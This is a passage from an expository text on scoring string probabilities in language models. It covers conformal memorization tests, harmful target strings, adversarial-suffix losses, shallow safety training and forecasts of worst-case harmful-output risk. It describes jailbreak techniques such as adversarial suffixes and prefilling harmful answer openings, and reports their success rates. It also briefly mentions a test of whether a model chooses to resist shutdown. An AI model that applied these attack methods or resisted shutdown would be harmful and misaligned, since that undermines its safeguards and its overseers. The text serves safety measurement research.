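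Their simplest example is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. They tried this on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages, because it was copying from the prompt. Without the second result, the first could look like evidence of extensive memorization.

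The formal version is a conformal test, which takes its name from a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from rankings. The passage under suspicion is the candidate, and the controls are N passages that the model can't have seen. The researcher selects the controls by the same rule as the candidates, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length, and scores them all in the same way. The candidate's p-value is

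(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

With 999 controls, four of which score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005.

If the candidate is an unseen passage drawn in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 0.5%. A researcher who claims memorization only when the p-value is at most 0.005 will therefore be wrong about an unseen passage at most 0.5% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only lower the error rate. With N controls, the smallest error rate a researcher can guarantee is 1 ÷ (N + 1).

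Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from the year after. With greedy decoding and 10-token targets, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate from the newer passages was 1.84%. Predictability alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction, although the comparison doesn't identify those passages. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage that produced the second figure contained older text.

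The probability that counts as high depends on the target's length. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the probability must exceed 0.95 for a 10-token target but only 0.0000089 for a 50-token target. The 0.001 threshold from the books study would be far too lenient for the short targets and about 110 times stricter than necessary for the long ones. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the estimated memorization rate is 1.06% with 10-token targets and 2.64% with 50-token targets, even though the model reproduces the short ones much more often.

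### Limits of the guarantee

The error rate is an average over all the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is above 0.1% for 44% of these sets, but below 0.18% for 95% of them.

The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A researcher who tested 5,000 unseen passages at the 0.1% level should expect about five false claims. Reducing the chance of any false claim to 0.1% with the standard correction would require about five million controls.

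Controls are also hard to choose well. Text published after the cutoff may quote older text, and if the model has memorized the quotation, the control gets a high score and raises the threshold, so the test misses memorized text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the estimated rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level the controls allowed. Controls that are less predictable than the candidates set the threshold too low, which makes the false positive rate higher than stated.

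A candidate that fails the test may still be in the model's memory, since a different prompt could bring it out.

### Thresholds for individual books

A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four Books3 titles with a newer book by the same author. They scored every window of both books with Llama 3.1 70B. They then removed quotations of older text from each newer book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and rounded its highest remaining score up to the next power of ten.

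| Training book | Newer book | Threshold | Coverage above threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

These thresholds are stricter than they look, because 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is a geometric mean of 0.38 per token. Apart from the quotations, the model did not assign a higher probability than that to any 50-token stretch of Dan Brown's newer novel.

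The conformal guarantee doesn't apply here because neighbouring windows share most of their text. The threshold is only the highest score that the control book reached, and one book per author is a small basis for comparison. But the results don't depend on its exact value, since raising each threshold by a factor of 100,000 still leaves coverage of 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Each model needs its own thresholds. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻²².

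### Evidence about the model and risk of output

If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand draws a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model may have memorized the passage, but users are extremely unlikely to see it by chance.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two requirements for calling a passage extractably memorized. Its score must exceed those of the matched controls, and the model must be likely to produce it within a realistic number of draws. A limit of 100,000 draws requires a probability of about 0.00003 per draw. Under that limit, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if near-exact copies count.

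Both requirements use the same probability, but we compare it with the scores of similar text to get evidence about the model, and with the number of queries to judge the risk of output. The request to repeat a passage is likely to produce it but gives no evidence of memorization, whereas the 10⁻²¹ passage gives such evidence but is very unlikely to be output. This matters in court because, as Cooper and colleagues argue in the books study, a model that has memorized a book might count as an infringing copy even if nobody can extract the text.

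The draws formula covers only random sampling. Cooper and colleagues used a beam search, which took about as much computation as 20 draws, to recover some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 draws would probably miss. Those passages made up 1.8% of the book. A low string probability therefore offers less protection against someone who can run a search on the model than against ordinary users.

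### What carries over to harmful strings

Hayes and colleagues suggest using their measure for harmful text too, and the draws formula applies unchanged. Suppose a harmful string has a probability of 10⁻⁹ after a given prompt. If a service answers that prompt ten million times a day, the string should appear 3.65 times a year on average, with a 97% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand answers a day, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,700 per year. A risk estimate should therefore state the query volume, and forecasts across many different queries need further assumptions.

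A researcher can also compare the string's score with those of matched controls. For the spare-key string, these could be 999 other five-token hiding places, such as "Behind the old garden shed", scored after the same prompt. If none of them reached 0.000346, the p-value would be 0.001, provided the real hiding place came from the same process as the others. That would be good evidence that the secret affects the model's probabilities, even though the model nearly always declines to reveal it. This method is close to the exposure measure from 2019. Another option is to score the same string after a prompt that leaves out the secret.

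For technical instructions, the controls could be wrong versions of the same step, with a different quantity or material. If the correct version scores no higher than the wrong ones, the model may have learned the style of such instructions but not their content.

The controls have to go through every step that the harmful string does, including any search for a prompt that raises its score. Cooper and colleagues used an automated search on Llama 2 13B to find a nonsensical 14-token prompt that made a famous 17-token quote by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky very likely. The same search found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Both targets reached a geometric mean probability above 0.9 per token. A high score after this kind of search may therefore result more from the search than from what the model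 learned.

High scores for short targets call for similar caution. Many answers can begin with "Sure, here is", so a high score for that phrase is only weak evidence of what the model would write next.

A third method is to score the same string with a reference model and compare the two probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2021, after finding that their model gave high probabilities to text such as the numbers from 1 to 100. They kept only samples that were unexpectedly likely compared with a smaller model or a standard compression program. Similarly, if a harmful string has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻²⁰ in another that was not trained on texts about the subject, the first model may have learned something specific.

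Cooper and colleagues consider a reference model unnecessary when matched controls are available. But good controls can be hard to write for harmful strings, and a reference model avoids this problem because it scores the same text. The difficulty is finding a comparable model, since a stronger one tends to give higher probabilities to fluent text in general.

The conclusion of the conformal test doesn't carry over to harmful answers. The test checks whether a passage behaves like text from the training data, but a model can combine general knowledge into dangerous instructions that nobody has written before. Memorization researchers subtract predictability because they don't want to measure it, but a harmful answer that follows predictably from the question is just as harmful. A string with a probability of 0.01 still appears in one answer out of a hundred, even if it scores no higher than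 its controls.

A low score is also less informative for harmful content than for a memorized passage. A memorized passage has one original wording, but many completions that the researcher didn't score would also be harmful.

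## Choosing harmful target strings and how their scores are used

A harmful answer has no original text to match, so a researcher has to choose which wording to score. Ideally, the target string would appear only when the model has done harm and would be likely whenever harm is likely. These aims conflict because a long, detailed string is clearly harmful but very unlikely to appear word for word, while a short opening is more likely to appear but may lead to a harmless answer.

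Researchers mainly use four kinds of target. For the spare-key prompt, they might look like this, with invented probabilities for the full answer and the opening:

| Kind of target | Example | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | A 40-token reply that gives the hiding place and directions to it | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Short sentence | "Under the blue flower pot" | 0.000346 |
| Agreeing opening | "Sure, here is" | 0.03 |
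| Keyword after a fixed opening | "blue", after "Under the" | 0.6 |

The largest of these numbers is more than 10¹⁴ times the smallest, although the model, the prompt and the secret are the same.

### Full answers and short sentences

The probability of a full harmful answer is easy to interpret. If the text is accurate and the model produces it word for word, harm has occurred, so the probability is a lower bound on the total probability of harmful output. But for a long answer the bound is usually too low to be useful. A model that gave the same information in half of its runs could still have a negligible score, because it would word the answer differently each time.

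The target's style also affects its score. If the target is copied from a manual with terse numbered steps, but the model usually writes in friendly paragraphs, the target loses probability at many tokens that carry no dangerous information. Safety training can affect these tokens too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identified tokens that a base version of Llama, trained only to continue text, favoured more than a safety-trained version did. Most were punctuation, line breaks and common words, not harmful terms. A lower score after safety training may therefore partly reflect a change in formatting habits. Taking the target's wording from text the model wrote under another prompt reduces this problem.

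A short sentence gives differences in style fewer tokens in which to lower the score. It works best when the dangerous information fits into a few words, such as a hiding place. If the harm requires a long procedure, a sentence that gives one step may be likely even though the model would get the other steps wrong. The score can also be too low because many models greet the user or restate the question before answering.

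### Agreeing openings and the adversarial-suffix loss

Agreeing openings became a common target through research on adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, needed a number that showed how close a suffix was to working. They used the loss

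L = −ln P(y* | x)

where x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y* is a fixed target string. This is the log score from teacher forcing with its sign reversed, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.05.

Zou and colleagues chose as their target the opening of a response in which the model agrees to the request and then repeats it. They decided against a specific harmful text because it would fit only one request, and the model may be more likely to give a different answer. They also decided against targeting just the first word, "Sure", because a suffix with instructions to forget the request and tell a joke would also score well.

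They also built two lists of 500 items each. The first contains harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens, 16 on average, and an attempt succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second contains instructions to do something harmful, and an attempt succeeds if the model makes a reasonable effort to comply, which may require human judgement. The table shows the success rates of their method and AutoPrompt, an earlier method, on the first 100 items of each list.

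| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | Zou and colleagues | 88% | 99% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Zou and colleagues | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |

Vicuna complied with 95 of 100 harmful requests under AutoPrompt, but someone who looked only at exact strings would have thought it fairly resistant. The columns are only loosely comparable, though, because the two lists contain different items.

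With the newer method, the average loss on the exact strings was 0.1 for Vicuna and 0.3 for Llama 2. For a 16-token string, a loss of 0.1 means a probability of 0.90 if the loss is summed over the tokens, as in the formula, but 0.20 if it is averaged over them, as in much software.

### Whether a low loss predicts a harmful answer

A low loss on an opening that agrees to the request is a weak predictor of harmful output. Zou and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they tested their suffixes on models they had not used in the search. During the first half of the search, the loss fell and the success rate on these models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened at a low level and the success rate declined.

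*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) compares the loss with the outcome for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, using a keyword check to decide which attempts succeeded. A high loss usually meant failure, but at low losses the successes and failures overlapped considerably. *AdvPrefix* (2024) explains part of the overlap. Prompts with a lower loss avoided direct refusals, but more than 80% of attempts still failed because more answers were incomplete or unfaithful to the request. Failure rates were high even when the researchers started the model's answer with "Sure, here is" followed by the request.

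Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide a refusal. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports failed cases in which the overall loss was low but the loss on the first token was much higher, so the model tended to open with a refusal.

An opening can also be unlikely because of its style. In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that rigid "Sure, here's" openings are not typical of many modern models. They also found that most of the search strategies they tested had little effect on how harmful the outputs were.

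The opening's probability is one term in a larger sum:

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(harm without that opening)

In the spare-key example, the opening "Sure, here is" has probability 0.03. If one in ten answers that begin this way reveals the location, the opening contributes 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 to the total. Unlike the probability of a harmful sentence, the opening's probability isn't a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and it isn't an upper bound either unless the second term is added.

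Both missing quantities matter in practice. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes answers that seem to comply but argue against the request, drift to another topic, give false information or become incoherent. In one example, an existing benchmark counts an answer as a success although its figure for a step in a dangerous procedure contradicts an expert's reference answer. Conversely, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that an answer may start with a refusal or a disclaimer and still include material that helps with the harmful goal. It therefore doesn't treat a refusal as the final verdict.

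Judging whole answers brings its own errors. According to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Such a judge would make agreeing openings look like better predictors of harm than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that false positives can accumulate when an attacker generates many candidates. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a test with 10,000 samples will produce about ten false positives, which could outnumber real cases of a rare harm.

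String scores are narrow, but their reproducibility is a good reason to keep them. Two laboratories with the same model, prompt and target string should get nearly the same score, whereas judges may disagree about the same answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends studying smaller problems with clear measures alongside broader assessments of harm. But if the target string is an opening that agrees to the request, its score is best read as a measure of how readily the model starts to comply.

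### Safety training and the first tokens

Safety training changes the beginning of an answer much more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Starting an answer with a refusal was enough to make even untuned models look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline don't usually go on to help.

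To see where the tuned and base models differ, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked and fed them to both versions of each model by teacher forcing. At each position they computed the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Bach and colleagues report the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. This means that a token drawn from the tuned model is typically six times as likely under that model as under the base model at early positions, but only about 1.6 times as likely at later ones.

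Qi and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. The human-written examples rarely include an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In later training, the model gets feedback on its own answers. Once these nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is rarely trained on text that follows a harmful opening. Bach and colleagues add that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them.

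This effect gives a harmful target a few very low token probabilities followed by mostly ordinary ones. Qi and colleagues measured it on 100 harmful answers and found that Llama 2 7B Chat had a substantially higher loss on the first few tokens than on later ones. The spare-key string shows the same pattern, with 78% of its negative log-probability in the first token.

In a long target, the early tokens have much less influence on the total negative log-probability. If the first token has probability 0.002 and the next 299 have probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.7, the first token contributes only about 5% of the total. The total then mostly measures how predictable the text is, and rewording the target could change it more than safety training does. It is therefore better to report the score of the first few tokens separately from the rest.

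Low probabilities on the opening tokens of a harmful answer offer no protection if someone else supplies those tokens. When Qi and colleagues supplied more and more of them, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

Some models have a different profile. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later positions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a training method that makes the model assess the request before it answers. In the resulting model, the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision and then fades. A researcher who scores a harmful answer directly after the prompt in such a model skips the step where it decides whether to refuse.

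### A keyword after a fixed opening

The fourth kind of target is a single informative word, scored after an opening that the researcher supplies. The score is the probability that the model produces that word next. Fixing the opening removes most of the variation in wording, so this score depends much less on style than the score of a full answer does.

But it also removes most of the effect of safety training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the differences between a safety-trained model and its base model tend to disappear after a long enough opening. The keyword score then reflects what information is in the model more than what the model would output to a user. The score is useful to someone who can write the start of the answer, or to a developer who wants to know whether the information is still in the model, but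 it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

A keyword can also be likely because it is easy to guess. After "Under the blue flower", the word "pot" would have a high probability even if the prompt contained no secret, whereas "blue" after "Under the" would not. The best keyword is one that a model without the information would probably get wrong. Wrong alternatives at the same position can serve as controls. Low scores also need checking, because the model may use a synonym or put an adjective before the keyword.

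### Forecasting from the scores of many prompts

Each score described so far applies to one prompt, but a public service receives millions of different prompts. Jones and colleagues used target scores to forecast how high the probability of a dangerous answer would get across many more prompts than they had tested.

Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological substances and wrote a target sentence for each. Each sentence names a key material or technique, which served as the keyword. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries per substance to draw out this information. They removed queries that already contained the keyword, since a real attacker wouldn't know it yet, and scored the rest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

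They used all three measures for different purposes. Most of the forecasts are of the probability of the specific sentence. Where they needed probabilities above 10%, they used the keyword after a fixed opening, because the full sentences rarely scored that high. For a smaller test, they sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This third measure covers many wordings, but it would also count a refusal that mentions the keyword in a warning.

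The forecast rests on a regularity in the highest scores. For each query, Jones and colleagues convert the probability p to

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They then rank the queries and plot ψ against the logarithm of n, where a query at level n is among the top 1/n of all queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the top end of this plot should often be close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

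As a simplified example with two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁹ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. These correspond to n = 100 and n = 1,000. This tenfold increase in n multiplies the magnitude of the exponent by two thirds, from 9 to 6, and a straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast for the highest probability is therefore 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries and about 0.002 among 100,000, even though no query in the test exceeded 10⁻⁶.

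Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to fit the method and 10,000 to 90,000 to test its predictions. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. For the highest probability in the larger set, which they call the worst-query risk, the method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The method underestimated the risk, which makes a model look safer than it is, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

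The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell as the test set grew, and with 1,000 test queries it was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the size of the larger set.

They made two other kinds of forecast. One was the fraction of queries whose keyword probability exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, when too few test queries exceeded it to measure the fraction directly. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, against 4.04 for the baseline. The other was the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one answer begins with the target sentence if the model answers each of n queries once:

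1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is calculated with the earlier formula for repeated draws, but with a different probability for each query. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. The average error for aggregate risk was 1.3 with 1,000 test queries, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

To plan further tests, Jones and colleagues also used forecasts based on the scores to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

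A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, far smaller than the billions of queries a popular service may receive.

Even a perfect forecast for the target sentence would leave out other ways to give the same instructions. One part of the study largely avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. With 100,000 system prompts, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose options such as resisting a shutdown. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers caution that such choices may not match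 what the model does in open-ended conversation.

For dangerous instructions, they acknowledge that a specific target misses equivalent wordings. Their example is two correct sentences that name the same ingredients in a different order, only one of which the score covers. To check whether their method still works when wording can vary, they ran the smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 sampled answers per query. The highest probabilities often followed a straight line here too, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.7 for exact sentences, because a few hundred samples can't measure probabilities far below 1%, so the possible errors are smaller. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, which is a fairer comparison.

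Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. This method draws harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

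## Why one string undercounts the total probability of harm

In the forecasting study, the probability of each target sentence left out correct answers that named the same ingredients in a different order. This undercount is larger when the target makes up a smaller share of the total harmful probability.

### The error is the inverse of the share

Write C for the harmful class, P(C) for the total harmful probability and p(y) for the string probability of one completion y in the class. The model can produce y only by producing something in C, so

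p(y) = P(C) × p(y | C)

The last factor is the probability that a harmful answer has exactly the wording y, which is the share of y. Rearranging gives

P(C) = p(y) ÷ p(y | C)

The total is therefore the score divided by the share. In the spare-key example, the share is 3.5%, so the total is about 29 times the score.

Suppose 1,000 wordings of a harmful answer each have a probability of 10⁻⁶. Their total probability is 10⁻³, so scoring only one of them gives an estimate 1,000 times too low. Scoring 20 of them still captures only 2% of the total. A tester would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one particular wording, but only about 3,000 for the same chance of seeing the harmful answer in any of its wordings.

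Real wordings rarely have probabilities this similar. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, argues against expecting paraphrases to have similar probabilities, because they seldom carry exactly the same information. A list of 20 wordings could therefore capture most of the total probability or almost none of it, depending on whether it includes the most probable ones.

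One string's share of the total probability can also change with the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 after one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 after a reworded prompt with the same information. The total is 0.60 both times, but anyone who scored only "urgent review" would think the probability of the urgent answer had fallen by more than half. Researchers therefore can't rely on the undercount canceling out when they compare two prompts.

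### The average gap is an entropy

In logarithms, the undercount is

ln P(C) − ln p(y) = −ln p(y | C)

Now suppose that y is a random harmful answer from the model, so that each wording turns up in proportion to its share. The average of the right-hand side is then

H = −Σ p(y | C) ln p(y | C), over every y in C

H is the entropy of the wordings within the harmful class, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. In the example with 1,000 equally likely wordings, H is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

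If H is 20 nats, the typical share is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If a model gives the harmful answer in 1% of its runs, a typical wording of that answer then has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The inverse of the typical share, e²⁰ or about 485 million, is the effective number of wordings, which is how many equally likely wordings would have the same entropy.

"Typical" here refers to an average of logarithms, and the most likely wording can have a much larger share. Suppose one wording accounts for 10% of the total and about 3.1 billion others split the rest evenly. The entropy is still 20 nats. Scoring the most likely wording alone would underestimate the total by a factor of 10, while scoring any one of the others would underestimate it by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The most likely wording always has a share of at least e⁻ᴴ, because the largest share can't be below the typical one.

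The entropy doesn't predict the error for a sentence that a researcher writes, which may be much smaller or much larger, because that sentence isn't a random draw from the model.

### Longer answers have more wordings

The undercount tends to grow with the length of the answer because each additional fact multiplies the number of possible versions. An answer with three facts, each of which can be phrased in ten ways, has 6,000 versions if the facts can come in any order. With a fourth fact, it has 240,000.

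Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe the variety of a model's output with a branching factor, B, which is the effective number of choices per token. Over N tokens, the effective number of outputs is Bᴺ. Applied to the wordings of one harmful answer, even a small branching factor soon gives a very large number:

| Length of answer | Effective wordings at B = 1.2 | Effective wordings at B = 1.5 |
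| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 6 | 58 |
| 50 tokens | 9,100 | 640 million |
| 200 tokens | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

In experiments with Llama models, the branching factor often fell as the text went on, which slows the growth of the gap but doesn't stop it. Training a base model to be a helpful, safe assistant lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the answer. This might suggest that an assistant has only a few ways to word anything.

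But these measurements cover every response the model might give to a prompt, so a model that nearly always declines in the same few words has a low branching factor however much its rare harmful answers vary. Yang, Li and Holtzman also found that inserting unexpected text can raise the branching factor again. A harmful answer from a model trained to refuse begins with an unexpected token, so its wording could vary more than that of an ordinary answer, although their experiments didn't test this.

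### Surface form competition

Researchers encountered the same undercount in multiple-choice tests, where the usual method was to score each listed answer and pick the most probable one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to say "bathtub", which isn't listed. The two strings mean roughly the same thing, yet probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". An option like "puddle" can then be picked even if the model gives baths in general a higher total probability.

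This is called surface form competition, because different wordings of the same meaning divide its probability among them. Holtzman and colleagues note that it can affect strings that differ only in capitalization. In another of their examples, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

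They also compared two reasons for a bar to close. The log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM". In natural logs, that makes the first about 55 times as probable, although the two explanations are equally good. When they put the reason first and scored the statement that the bar closed, the log-probability was about −12 with either reason, because the scored string was the same and the wordings no longer competed.

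Their proposed correction is to divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short, generic prompt:

P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | generic prompt)

In the bar example, the generic prompt is just "because". Comparing the two prompts can help because each probability equals the meaning's total probability times the wording's share of that total. If "whirlpool bath" is an equally rare way to say "bath" after both prompts, its share cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The result is the ratio of the two totals, which measures how much the question raised the probability of the meaning.

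Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 13 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It was the best method, or tied for best, on 63% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on an easier science set from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers in the easier set were stock phrases with a high probability after any prompt, so the division penalized them.

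Their evidence that competition causes the errors is mixed. To remove the competition, they reversed the order of cause and effect in one dataset, as in the bar example. If competition had been the main problem, uncorrected scoring should have improved. It improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation more directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* by measuring the total probability of the listed answers. Unlisted synonyms can account for at most the remaining probability. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be chosen.

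They then reduced the competition by including the answer choices in the prompt. With the choices labelled by letter and one worked example, all six models put nearly 100% of their probability on the listed answers. Putting more probability on those answers didn't always make the models more accurate. Two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, did best with the prompt that led them to put the least probability on the listed answers. The two strongest models did become more accurate as they put more probability on the listed answers, but Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally made these models' results worse.

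The identity behind the undercount is arithmetic, so these findings don't weaken it. They concern whether competition explains wrong answers, and a model can put all its probability on the listed options while giving a wrong one the most. Similarly, how often a model gives harmful instructions is a separate question from whether those instructions are correct.

Neither technique gives the total probability of harm. The correction yields a ratio that can exceed one, so it isn't a probability. Showing the model a list of harmful answers would raise the list's share of the probability, but it would also change the prompt and possibly reveal the secret. The leftover probability is also a poor guide, because most of it belongs to refusals. For the spare-key string, we can conclude from it only that the total lies between 0.000346 and 1.

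### The measured gap for near-copies

In their 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues measured how much probability is missed by counting only the exact string when the model has memorized a passage. They counted a 50-token continuation as a near-copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are more than a trillion variants within two substitutions, so they used a beam search to find likely near-copies and added up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all near-copies.

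The exact text of the *Gatsby* passage described earlier had a probability of 0.1431, while the full set of near-copies from the search had a total probability of at least 0.716. The exact text therefore accounts for at most 20% of that total.

The undercount also affects how many passages count as extractable. With OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the search found that 1.42% passed the threshold of 0.001 on the exact text alone and 2.57% passed when near-copies counted. Teacher forcing catches exact matches that the search misses and raises the first figure to 1.61%, so near-copies increase the count by at least 60%. Counting them produced few false alarms. Across three sizes of OLMo 2, only five of 5,000 newer passages passed, and all five contained text that had been online before the models' training.

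For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 of 13,390 overlapping passages passed the threshold, 1,606 of them only because near-copies were counted. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had zero probability because at least one of its tokens was outside the top 40. Across the 1,606 passages, the total probability of a passage's near-copies averaged 0.086, so the model would produce one of them about once every 12 runs.

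In the most extreme case, the exact text had zero probability and its near-copies had at least 0.863. The researchers' copy of the novel contained a typo, "whe Daisy", and the model wrote "when Daisy". The text with only this typo corrected had a probability of 0.628. In another passage, the copy had an extra space after a dash. A researcher who makes a similar slip in a harmful target could get a score of zero for an answer the model gives most of the time.

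Cooper and colleagues also calculated the exact text's share of the near-copy total for every passage that passed the threshold. The medians vary widely:

| Model and text | Median share of exact text | Typical undercount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B, Enron e-mail | 61.94% | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 27.53% | 3.6 times |
| Pythia 1B, Enron e-mail | 4.69% | 21 times |
| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.03% | 3,300 times |

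The search may have missed some near-copies, so the true shares could be lower and the undercounts larger. Larger Pythia models put more of their probability on the exact e-mail text, whereas larger Llama 2 models spread more of it over variants of *Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may have trained on several editions of the novel. The shares differ too much for any standard factor to convert an exact score into a total.

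### Small edits and full paraphrases

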